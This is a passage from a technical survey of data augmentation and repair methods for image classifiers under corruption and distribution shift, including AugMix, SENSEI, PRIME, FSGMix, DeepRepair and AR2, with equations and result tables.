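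$$-\log p(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p, p', p''), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p'\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p''\,\|\,M]\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] = \sum_{j} p(j)\,\log\frac{p(j)}{M(j)}$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the sum runs over all labels j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreement. For example, suppose a network has only two labels, "cat" and "dog", and gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.6 for one mixture and 0.3 for the other. The average probability is 0.6. The three KL terms are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and the divergence is their average, about 0.137. If the network gave the same probability for all three versions, the divergence would be zero.

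The correct label y appears only in the first term, which covers the original image. Without that term, a network could minimize the loss by giving the same output for every image.

### Results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with several well-known augmentations. Cutout blanks out a random part of each image. Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix replaces part of one image with part of another. AutoAugment is a set of operations that an automatic search selected for high accuracy on ordinary images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlap with the test corruptions. The table gives the average error rates, in percent, of four network designs.

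| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 56.1 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 26.0 | 52.5 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 38.3 |

AugMix more than halved the error on CIFAR-10-C without raising the error on clean images. Cutout and CutMix reduced the clean error but slightly increased the error on CIFAR-10-C, so an augmentation that helps on ordinary test images may not help on shifted ones. AugMix also brought the networks' confidence closer to their accuracy, reducing the typical gap on CIFAR-10-C from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points.

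To find out which parts of the method mattered, Hendrycks and colleagues added them one by one to a network with 26.9% error on CIFAR-10-C. Adding variety through random chains reduced the error to 17.0%, which was most of the total improvement. Mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4, and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6 baseline was somewhat worse than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported for the same design. Error fell on all 15 corruptions. It fell most on contrast, from 79 to 58, even though the training had excluded the contrast operation, and by only 8 points on fog, from 75 to 67.

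### SENSEI's search for the worst variant

Gao and colleagues took their idea from fuzz testing, in which programmers repeatedly alter valid inputs to find ones that make a program fail. SENSEI alters each training image with up to six operations: rotation by up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to 10% of the image size, and small changes of shear, zoom, brightness and contrast. A list of numbers ρ, such as the angle and the shift, describes each variant. The aim is to find network weights θ that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted variant of each image:

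$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\rho}\; \ell\big(\theta,\, t(\rho, x),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here t(ρ, x) is the altered image and ℓ is the loss. Finding the true maximum is impractical because the loss rises and falls irregularly as an image turns or moves, so a program that climbs from one starting point easily gets stuck at a local maximum. Gao and colleagues show a traffic sign that a network classified correctly until they rotated it by one degree.

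SENSEI instead uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a small population of candidates by recombining and altering them. After a first pass over the original images, it does the following for each image in every later pass:

1. It creates new lists of settings from the current ones. A crossover joins the start of one list to the end of another, so (12° rotation, 2-pixel shift, −0.05 shear) and (−8°, −3 pixels, 0.1) might give (12°, −3 pixels, 0.1). A mutation changes a single setting.
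2. It applies each new list to the original image and calculates the network's loss on the result.
3. It trains the network on the variant with the highest loss, and keeps the lists with the highest losses as parents for the next pass.

The operations always start from the original image, so distortions do not build up. The search also adapts to the network as it learns, since a variant that was hard in one pass may be easy in the next.

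Many images are easy for the network in all their variants, so searching for their worst variant wastes time. A second version, SENSEI-SA, stops altering an image when the network's loss on it and its variants is no higher than a threshold, usually 0.001. It resumes when the loss on the image rises above the threshold.

### Datasets, baselines and gains

Gao and colleagues trained 15 networks on five datasets: German traffic signs, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN), and faces labelled with age. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly in every altered version. The table gives averages in percent. The test with six operations leaves out the two face networks.

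| Training | Three operations | Six operations |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| One random variant | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| Worst of ten random variants | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| SENSEI | 79.9 | 66.0 |

Random alteration alone accounts for most of the improvement. The genetic search added 4.6 points over picking the worst of ten random variants with three operations, and 6.6 points with six. Accuracy on unaltered images rose on four datasets but fell on Fashion-MNIST, from 92.8% to 89.5%. Mixup was more accurate than SENSEI on unaltered images in four of the five datasets, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.7%, compared with 70.7% for SENSEI.

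SENSEI-SA cut training time by 25% on average compared with the worst-of-ten method, and its robust accuracy was about 3 points higher. Training time on CIFAR-10 fell from 192 minutes to 120, but training on faces took as long as before, because age is so hard to judge from a face that few images became easy enough to skip.

One comparison is relevant to repair because it began with networks that had finished standard training. Gao and colleagues generated as many variants as SENSEI would have tried, added the worst one for each image to the training data, and trained for five more passes. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only 43.7%. They attribute the difference from SENSEI to the variants staying fixed while the network changed. But five passes are also far fewer than a full training run, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

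The test images were new, but all these tests changed them with the same operations used in training. The results show that SENSEI finds hard rotations and shifts more efficiently than random sampling, but they provide no evidence about fog, noise or blur.

### A distance between augmentations and corruptions

Hendrycks and colleagues made the test of AugMix harder by removing the augmentation operations that overlap with ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this precaution is not enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 using one type of operation at a time, with several altered copies of each image laid over each other, and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Geometric operations still greatly reduced the error, while colour operations did not, because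 several slightly shifted copies of an image laid over each other look like a blurred image.

Mintun and colleagues therefore measure how close an augmentation comes to a corruption. They take a network with standard training and use the numbers in its last hidden layer as a description of an image. The description f(t) of a transformation t is the average change it causes in these numbers over 100 images. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation and a corruption is then

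$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\,[f(c)] \big\|$$

where A is a sample of 100,000 transformations from the augmentation, and the second term is the average description of the corruption.

For example, if each description had only two numbers, a corruption at (3, 4) would be 5, 1 and 10.8 away from sampled augmentations at (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−6, −2). The minimal sample distance would be 1. The average of the three augmentations is 5.4 away from the corruption, which would suggest that they have little to do with it.

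Mintun and colleagues use the minimum distance because a few similar training examples are enough to keep a network's error on a corruption low. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. They then tested all 512 combinations of nine augmentation operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions (brightness was an exception), so networks usually did better on corruptions that resembled their training images.

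### Smaller gains on unfamiliar corruptions

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns, and chose the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by a related distance measure. They set the severities so that a network with standard training made about as many errors on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed.

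The table gives error rates in percent for ResNet-50. Stylized-ImageNet adds training images repainted in the styles of various artworks, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of each image.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
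| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new set of corruptions Patch Gaussian loses nearly all its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half. On the CIFAR-10 version of the test, AugMix's gain fell from 15.9 points to 11.1. The new corruptions are not simply harder, since five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on them than on the old ones.

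Even the 5.3-point gain may overstate how well AugMix handles unfamiliar corruptions. Almost half of it comes from one type of noise, on which the error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this noise resembles the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, and that their measure may have overstated its distance. On the other nine corruptions, AugMix's average gain is about 3 points, and on sparkles it is 0.1.

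SENSEI's reported gains are the least informative about unforeseen shifts, because its training and test images were altered with the same operations. That may not matter to a developer who expects only rotated and translated images, but one who expects fog would need a separate test.

### Broader augmentation

Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many operations that did not resemble a corruption raised the error only slightly, as long as a few similar ones were present. A broader augmentation should therefore help with more corruptions with little added error.

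*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) follows this approach. It replaces AugMix's fixed operations with three large families of random changes: smooth distortions of an image's shape, changes to its colour, and filters that can blur or sharpen it. It then mixes the results with the original image, much as AugMix does. On ImageNet-C, PRIME lowered the mean corruption error to 57.5, against 65.3 for AugMix and 76.7 for standard training. Its accuracy on clean images was 77.0%, half a point below AugMix's. The loss of clean accuracy was larger on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where PRIME raised accuracy on corrupted images from 49.7% to 71.6% but lowered it on clean ones from 88.0% to 85.9%.

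PRIME's success also fits the similarity explanation. Modas and colleagues generated 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 photographs and looked for the one closest to each corrupted version of the same photograph. The average distance was less than half as large for PRIME as for AugMix. An augmentation can resemble a corruption without using the same operation. PRIME adds no noise, but its colour changes alone raised accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 67.4%, because mixing several recoloured copies produces a grainy picture. These experiments show that a broader augmentation covers more of the benchmark, but not that a network can handle a corruption far from everything in its training.

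A theoretical argument for breadth comes from Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. They consider augmentations that can produce any small change to an image. A network that classifies all these versions correctly also tends to tolerate small changes to its own weights, which they call a flat minimum. From this they derive a bound on the network's loss under a shift from P to Q:

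$$\text{loss on } Q \;<\; \text{loss on augmented training data} \;+\; D(P,Q) \;+\; C$$

The term C depends on the size of the network and the number of training examples, and shrinks when the augmentation covers a wider area around each image. D(P, Q), which augmentation does not change, is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is close to 1 for clear and foggy photographs, which are easy to tell apart. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is almost uninformative for such a large shift, though it is more useful for mild ones.

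Yoo and Yoon also measured how many augmented images stay close to the original. On CIFAR-100, AugMix produces many such images, while DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by perturbing an image-processing network, produces almost none. They report that augmentations that produce more images close to the original helped more consistently across corruptions, adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to mislead a network) and changes in image style.

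Training on images from the web also adds breadth, but it has a similar limit. Li and colleagues designed six distortions to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data, and found that models of the time, including GPT-4o, struggled significantly with them.

### Generated images

Image generators can add new pictures to the training data instead of altering existing ones. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) used a million images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. They repainted some of the real and generated images in the style of random paintings, and added TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen operation to each image. The table gives the gains over standard training on the 200-class TinyImageNet, in percentage points.

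| Training | Clean images | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 0.4 | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 6.1 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Generated images alone | 11.4 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Generated images, styles and TrivialAugment | 11.1 | 24.6 | 13.7 |

The combined method improved accuracy the most on both corruption sets, though it still helped much less on the unfamiliar one. Using generated images alone improved accuracy equally on both, which makes sense because these images do not imitate any particular corruption. But accuracy on clean images rose even more, so these gains may only reflect better overall accuracy.

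Some of the gain on TinyImageNet may come from extra data, because the generated images came from a generator trained on ImageNet, which contains many more photographs. On CIFAR-100, where the generator imitated the classifier's own training data, generated images alone added only about 3 points on each of the three tests. Siedel and colleagues also report the best of three runs. The repainting makes each pass through the data take about 2.6 times as long.

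Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained every generator only on the classifier's own training set to remove the influence of outside data. They combined four types of generator with four classifier designs on six datasets, two of them medical. Adding generated images sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The images helped most when they were hard to distinguish from real ones and the classifier still had room to improve. Ordinary augmentation, with the same number of extra images, achieved most of the largest gains without a generator. The tests used unshifted images, so whether the same holds under a shift is an open question. The results suggest that a generator trained on a hospital's own scans may add little to what rotations and crops provide.

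A generator trained on broader data can add new information, but its images may not replace real photographs. *Fast and Useful* (2026) tests classifiers for 100 ImageNet classes that learned only from generated images. The best reached 45.1% on ordinary photographs, against 77.1% for a classifier trained on 500 real photographs per class. The gap was similar on newly collected photographs, at 37.4% against 66.1%. However, the generated images were slightly better on sketches, at 23.0% against 21.1%, and about equal on artistic renditions. One likely reason is that the generator had itself learned from drawings and paintings. The choice of generator also mattered a great deal, as images from a faster, compressed version gave only 17.1% on ordinary photographs. Selecting among the generated images can also help. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*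 (2026) reports better results on Tiny-ImageNet-C and other shifted test sets when classifiers train on a chosen subset.

Generative models can also edit existing photographs. Standard software imitates fog by changing the brightness and rain by adding noise. According to *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), such effects cannot reproduce reflections on a wet road, snow settling on objects, or fog scattering light. The study compares two standard programs with four AI image editors, which follow written instructions such as a request for heavy rain and wet roads. An editor may produce more realistic training images of rain, but the developer must first know that rain is the problem.

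## Augmenting training data from collected failures: FSGMix and DeepRepair

The images that a deployed classifier gets wrong show its developers what the shift looks like, but training on them directly works poorly when there are few of them. In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, Ren, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on 1,000 failures, and it then classified only 13.7% of similar failures correctly. Their alternative, FSGMix, mixes altered copies of training images, as AugMix does, but uses the failures to learn how much weight to give each alteration. DeepRepair, which Yu and colleagues published in the same year, uses style transfer to copy the appearance of failing images onto clean ones.

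### How FSGMix learns its weights

FSGMix alters an image in seven ways: autocontrast (which stretches the image's brightness over the full range), rotation, solarising, and the four possible combinations of these three. This gives seven altered versions of an image I, O₁(I) to O₇(I). The augmented image is their weighted sum, and FSGMix learns the weights from the repair set.

For each failing image Iⱼ with correct label yⱼ, the program searches for weights that would lead the existing network f to classify the mixture correctly:

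$$w^{j} = \arg\min_{w}\; J\Big(f\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,O_i(I_j)\Big),\, y_j\Big)$$

Here J is the cross-entropy loss. Neither the network nor the seven altered versions change during this search, so the program has only seven numbers to adjust. The mixture is linear in the weights, which makes the effect of each weight on the loss easy to calculate:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial J}{\partial m_p}\; O_i(I_j)_p$$

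where mₚ is the brightness of pixel p in the mixture. If the network would do better with more brightness in the places where the rotated version is bright, gradient descent raises the weight of rotation.

A thousand failures yield a thousand lists of weights. FSGMix summarises them with a Gaussian mixture model, a probability distribution that consists of several bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(w) = \sum_{k} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(w;\,\mu_k,\,\Sigma_k)$$

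Each cluster k has a share πₖ of the total, a centre μₖ, and a matrix Σₖ that describes its spread and the correlations between weights. If half the failures need a weight of 0.8 on rotation and 0.1 on solarising, and the other half need the reverse, the average list has 0.45 for both, which suits neither half. A model with two clusters represents each half separately, so when it draws a high weight for rotation, the weight for solarising is usually low. Expectation maximisation fits the model by alternating between estimating which cluster each list belongs to and recalculating the clusters from those estimates.

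Retraining then works much as in AugMix, with the same penalty for disagreement between the outputs for an image and its two mixtures, but the program draws the mixture weights from the fitted model.

The search finds weights that make a damaged image easier to recognise, but retraining on clean images needs weights that make a clean image look damaged in the same way. These need not be the same weights, and Ren and colleagues justify treating them as the same only by intuition. The method makes more sense when the training images are the failures themselves. The mixtures are then versions of the failing image that the network can nearly recognise already, and the penalty for disagreement pulls the network's output for the failing image towards its output for those versions.

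### FSGMix on similar failures

Ren and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a common image classifier design, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They damaged the 10,000 test images with a random weighting of the seven alterations and collected those the network then misclassified. A random 1,000 of these failures formed the repair set, and the rest formed the test set. The table gives percentage accuracy on this test set, averaged over ten runs. The unrepaired network scores zero because it misclassified every image in the set.

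| Method | Training on the failures alone | Training on the failures and the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without augmentation | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| AugMix | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| FSGMix with one fixed list of weights | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| FSGMix with independent weights | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| FSGMix with the Gaussian mixture | 26.9 | 27.2 |

When training uses the failures alone, the learned weights beat AugMix by 4.6 points. Adding the original training data reduces the lead to 0.9 points. This fits the explanation above, since 50,000 of the 51,000 training images are then clean. FSGMix would therefore be most useful to a team that no longer has its training data, though even then it leaves almost three quarters of the failures uncorrected.

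Part of the benefit is also specific to the kind of damage in the repair set. When Ren and colleagues damaged the test images with three other random weightings, the version trained on failures alone corrected 22.2% of the resulting failures on average, down from 26.9%. The version that also used the original data fell from 27.2% to 21.0%. They did not test AugMix this way, so it is unclear whether FSGMix still outperforms it on damage that the repair set does not represent.

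The same seven alterations produced both the test damage and the augmentation, so some choice of weights could recreate the test damage almost exactly. The experiment tests only whether FSGMix can find useful weights. It does not test damage such as fog or motion blur, which no weighting of rotation, solarising and contrast can produce. Ren and colleagues also kept the version of each model with the highest test accuracy, which somewhat inflates the scores, and they did not report accuracy on clean images. They describe the evaluation as preliminary.

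### Style transfer as augmentation

Style transfer is not limited to a fixed list of operations. It redraws a content image with the colours and textures of a style image. Siedel and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 finding that image classifiers represent content and style in ways that a program can manipulate separately. The first version needed a slow optimisation for every picture. Later versions pass the picture through an encoder, adjust the resulting numbers, and turn them back into an image with a decoder.

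One simple adjustment is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), the one that Siedel and colleagues use. The encoder describes an image with many grids of numbers called channels, each of which responds to some visual feature. AdaIN shifts and stretches each channel c of the content image until it has the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the matching channel s of the style image:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c, s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

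For example, suppose one channel records brightness and has the values 60, 60, 100 and 100 at four places in a clear photograph. Its mean is 80 and its standard deviation is 20. If the same channel of a foggy photograph has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, the clear photograph's values become 140, 140, 160 and 160. The picture is now brighter and has less contrast, as it would in fog, but the last two places are still brighter than the first two. The object keeps its outline, so the training label stays correct.

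DeepRepair uses a more elaborate method called WCT², from Yoo, Uh and colleagues (2019), in *Photorealistic Style Transfer via Wavelet Transforms*. It also matches the correlations between channels. If Σ_c and Σ_s are the covariance matrices of the content and style channels, the transformation is

$$F_{\text{new}} = \Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_c^{-1/2}\,(F_c - \mu_c) + \mu_s$$

The factor with Σ_c removes the correlations of the content image (whitening), and the factor with Σ_s introduces those of the style image (colouring).

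Earlier methods of this type distorted straight lines and fine structures, which matters little in a painting but spoils a photograph. Yoo and colleagues blame max pooling, the step in which the encoder shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. For a block with 6 and 8 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row, it keeps the 8, and the decoder can't recover the rest. WCT² replaces this step with a Haar wavelet transform, which turns the same block into four numbers:

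| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | (6 + 8 + 2 + 4) / 2 | 10 |
| Right minus left | (8 − 6 + 4 − 2) / 2 | 2 |
| Bottom minus top | (2 + 4 − 6 − 8) / 2 | −4 |
| Diagonal difference | (6 − 8 − 2 + 4) / 2 | 0 |

The decoder can rebuild all four original numbers from these four values. For example, the top left number is (10 − 2 + 4 + 0) / 2 = 6. Only the overall level continues through the encoder, and the three differences, which record edges, go directly to the decoder.

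In their reported results, Yoo and colleagues adjusted only the overall level and left the differences unchanged. This suits turning an afternoon scene into a sunset, because windows and ropes stay sharp, but it is questionable for imitating a corruption. Fog and low contrast change the general look of a picture, but blur removes edges and noise adds differences between neighbouring pixels. With that setting, the method takes all its fine detail from a clean photograph, so it should have trouble reproducing blur or noise.

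### Clustering the failures and retraining

DeepRepair needs the trained network, the original training data and a set of failures. It redraws clean training images in the style of failing ones and retrains the network on the results. According to *An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors* (Yue, 2023), it also applies AugMix to combine the images further. For example, a clean picture of a ship might take on the graininess of a misclassified picture of a dog, and the network learns to classify the grainy picture as a ship. Nobody has to identify the graininess as Gaussian noise or write a program to simulate it.

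Failures can differ a good deal among themselves, so Yu and colleagues first group them by k-means clustering. If zᵢ is a list of numbers that describes image i, this algorithm looks for groups C₁ to C_K with centres μ₁ to μ_K that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i \in C_k} \| z_i - \mu_k \|^2$$

The algorithm starts with a guess at the cluster centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The clusters then guide the choice of style images. If 900 of 1,000 failures were slightly noisy and 100 were very noisy, choosing style images at random would make only about a tenth of the altered training images resemble the very noisy group. Choosing by cluster could give that group a larger share. Yu and colleagues present the clustering as an important improvement on style transfer alone.

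### DeepRepair on fifteen corruptions

The original experiments used CIFAR-10, the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and three convolutional networks. For every network and corruption, 1,000 failures guided the repair and the remaining failures formed the test set, so the unrepaired network again scores zero. The experiments compared DeepRepair with four augmentation methods, including AugMix, and two other repair methods.

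On Gaussian noise, DeepRepair corrected 55.2% of AllConvNet's remaining failures, and AugMix corrected 36.2%. On defocus blur with a WideResNet, DeepRepair corrected 75.0% and AugMix 79.4%. Since DeepRepair includes AugMix's mixing, adding the failure styles raised the correction rate by roughly 19 percentage points in the first case and lowered it by roughly 4 in the second.

The style transfer method preserves edges, which would explain its poor result on blur, but its good result on noise is unexpected, so preserving detail cannot fully explain the results. Even an inaccurate imitation of noise may introduce enough roughness to help. PRIME's recoloured copies also prepared networks for noise, although they contained none.

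In a longer journal version published in 2021, Yu and colleagues also tested two recurrent networks, which process an input piece by piece and carry information from one piece to the next. Over the 15 corruptions, accuracy rose by an average of 62.88% for the three convolutional networks and 39.02% for the two recurrent ones. DeepRepair outperformed the earlier repair methods on most corruptions and also raised accuracy on clean data. These results are more general across network types, but the shifts were still the same 15 synthetic corruptions.

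### What a score on failures leaves out

The original network scores zero on its own collected failures, so any new network looks like an improvement. Yan and colleagues separately trained two ImageNet classifiers that each had a 21.7% error rate, with 5.2 points of that coming from images the other got right. Either classifier would therefore "repair" about 24% of the other's failures, even though no repair had taken place. Fine-tuning usually changes a network less than retraining does, so the corresponding figure for FSGMix and DeepRepair may be lower, but it will not be zero. A score such as FSGMix's 26.9% is only meaningful when compared with the score of a control that received the same amount of training without guidance from failures. AugMix is close to such a control.

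The score also ignores corrupted images that the network had classified correctly. In the earlier *DeepRepair* example, the network misclassified 28,218 of 50,000 images with Gaussian noise. If a repair corrected half of these failures and caused no new errors, accuracy on noisy images would rise from 44% to 72%. If it also made the network misclassify a fifth of the noisy images it had gotten right, accuracy would rise only to 63%, but the score on failures would still be 50%. Clean accuracy, which Yu and colleagues report separately, would not reveal the difference either, because the regression faults would be on noisy images.

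Another concern is that a random split can put versions of the same photograph among both the guiding images and the test failures, and Yu and colleagues describe no step to keep a photograph's five versions together. The overlap depends on how the 28,218 failures are distributed across the 10,000 photographs. About 7% of the test failures share a photograph with one of the 1,000 guiding images if the network fails on nearly every photograph at two or three severities, and about 13% do if it fails on each photograph at all five severities or none.

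This overlap probably helps DeepRepair less than it would help a method that trains directly on the failures, because a style image contributes its textures and colours but little of its subject. But it still weakens the claim that the test failures are new. The guiding images also come from the same 10,000 photographs whose clean versions make up the standard test set. Dividing the photographs before corrupting them would avoid both problems. In FSGMix's experiment, each photograph appears only once, so the repair and test failures share no photographs.

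The design also limits each repair set to failures from a single corruption, whereas a camera on a real road might record fog, blur and low light in the same week. Clustering could be most valuable for such a mixture, where it could separate failures with different causes. With one corruption at a time, it can only separate failures by severity or type of picture.

### A re-test on whole corrupted datasets

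Mean corruption error, which counts every corrupted image, not only former failures, avoids two of these problems. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) used it to compare their own repair method with DeepRepair, AugMix and SENSEI. The table gives results for a ResNet-34 network. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Clean error, CIFAR-10 (%) | mCE, CIFAR-10-C | Clean error, CIFAR-100 (%) | mCE, CIFAR-100-C |
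|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8.6 | 94.2 | 27.4 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.2 | 82.0 | 31.7 | 69.2 |
| SENSEI | 8.1 | 82.4 | 26.3 | 70.8 |
| AugMix | 7.8 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 61.4 |
| DeepRepair | 6.2 | 40.5 | 29.5 | 61.3 |
| AR2 | 7.5 | 30.4 | 27.4 | 48.7 |

DeepRepair again reduces error substantially, so its gains do not depend on a test set made up of failures. However, it beats AugMix, which has not seen any failures, by only 2.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.1 on CIFAR-100-C. On clean images, DeepRepair has the lowest error of all the methods on CIFAR-10, but it raises the error on CIFAR-100 from 27.4% to 29.5%.

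The better method for a particular corruption changes between experiments. On CIFAR-10-C, DeepRepair is worse than AugMix on Gaussian noise (75.2 against 68.5) and better on defocus blur (23.9 against 29.1), the reverse of the two results quoted from the original experiments. On CIFAR-100-C the order switches back, with DeepRepair better on Gaussian noise (80.5 against 85.2) and worse on defocus blur (52.0 against 49.0). A developer could not use any one of these experiments to choose a method for a noisy camera.

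AR2 itself takes a different approach. Zhang and colleagues observed that corruption changes which parts of a picture a network relies on. They measure this with a class activation map, a grid that records how strongly each area of an image supports a given label. If Fₖ(x) is channel k in the last convolutional layer and v the weight that connects this channel to label c, the map is

$$M_c(x) = \sum_k v_{k,c}\, F_k(x)$$

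AR2 keeps a frozen copy of the original network as a reference. It then trains a second copy to produce the reference's map for the clean image x, both when it receives x and when it receives the corrupted version x′:

$$L = \sum_{c}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(M_c(x),\, M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(M_c(x'),\, M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, α sets the balance between the two terms, and the sum runs over the labels with the highest predicted probability for either image. This step changes only the convolutional layers. Because it does not reward correct answers, AR2 alternates it with ordinary fine-tuning on clean and corrupted images, for 30 rounds on the CIFAR datasets.

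AR2 has much more information than DeepRepair, so its large lead does not show that matching these maps is better than copying styles. AR2 generates its training images with the same programs that produced the benchmark, at the middle severity, and builds a separate network for each of the 15 corruptions. The table gives the clean error of the worst of these networks. DeepRepair has to infer the corruption from examples. A team whose images come from an unfamiliar scanner would have to do the same, because it has no program that reproduces the scanner's effect and no clean versions of its scans.

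Zhang and colleagues also tested whether repairing a network for one corruption worsens its performance on others, and report that it rarely does. This is encouraging for a system that faces several conditions, though someone would still have to choose among 15 repaired networks or find a way to combine the repairs.

### The gap between a copied style and the real corruption

An experimenter can directly measure how well style transfer reproduces a corruption by repeating the same training with images from the real corruption program. Yue did this for object detectors, which locate and name each object in a picture. Detection is a useful test because a street scene contains many objects of different sizes, whereas a CIFAR-10 picture shows one.

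Yue simplified DeepRepair by leaving out AugMix, which the detection software did not include. This version uses WCT² to redraw the training images of COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, then fine-tunes the detector for one pass over the redrawn and original images. The table shows the results of a pilot experiment with one detector. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them.

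| Training | Clean images | Failing images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 36.6 | 16.3 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning with 1,000 failures | 35.8 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| Simplified DeepRepair, 118,287 images | 36.3 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| The same with the real corruption | 36.3 | 24.6 | 30.5 |

Augmenting with the real corruption raises the score on failing images by 8.3 points, while augmenting with copied styles raises it by 0.6. The last two rows are otherwise the same, so the weak point is the imitation, not altering the whole training set. If the imitation were perfect, augmentation would also beat fine-tuning on the failures and lose less accuracy on clean images.

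Yue then repeated the comparison with seven detectors and 15 corruptions, all at the middle severity. The thesis summarizes the results as the relative improvement in the average of the clean and failing scores. Fine-tuning on failures and clean images together improved this average by 10.5% and was the best of seven methods in 72 of the 105 cases. The simplified DeepRepair improved it by 0.5% and was best in seven cases. It took 9.6 hours per repair on one graphics processor, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning.

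The results by corruption fit the way WCT² treats fine detail. On failing images, the simplified DeepRepair gave clear gains for contrast, frost and fog, which alter the general appearance of a scene. Scores fell for defocus, glass and motion blur, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, which alter edges and small structures. It did best on contrast, where it had the largest gain on failing images and the smallest loss on clean ones of the methods compared. Yue points out that style transfer methods were not designed with corruptions in mind, and suggests replacing WCT² with a noise-removal network run in reverse.

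This is not a fair test of DeepRepair as Yu and colleagues designed it, because AugMix may account for much of DeepRepair's success on CIFAR-10. AugMix alone comes within two points of DeepRepair in the re-test by Zhang and colleagues, and style transfer alone achieves little in Yue's experiments. The simplified version clearly does less harm than fine-tuning to performance on clean images. Its loss was within 1% in most cases and always below 2.5%, whereas the detectors that Yue fine-tuned on failures gradually got worse on clean images as training went on.

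### Styles from paintings

If copied styles resemble the real corruption so poorly, some of their benefit may come from giving the training images more varied textures. Researchers had used style transfer for that purpose before DeepRepair, such as in Stylized-ImageNet (2019), one of the augmentations that Mintun and colleagues tested. Siedel and colleagues explain that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet's repainted photographs must rely on shape rather than texture, which makes it more resistant to corruption.

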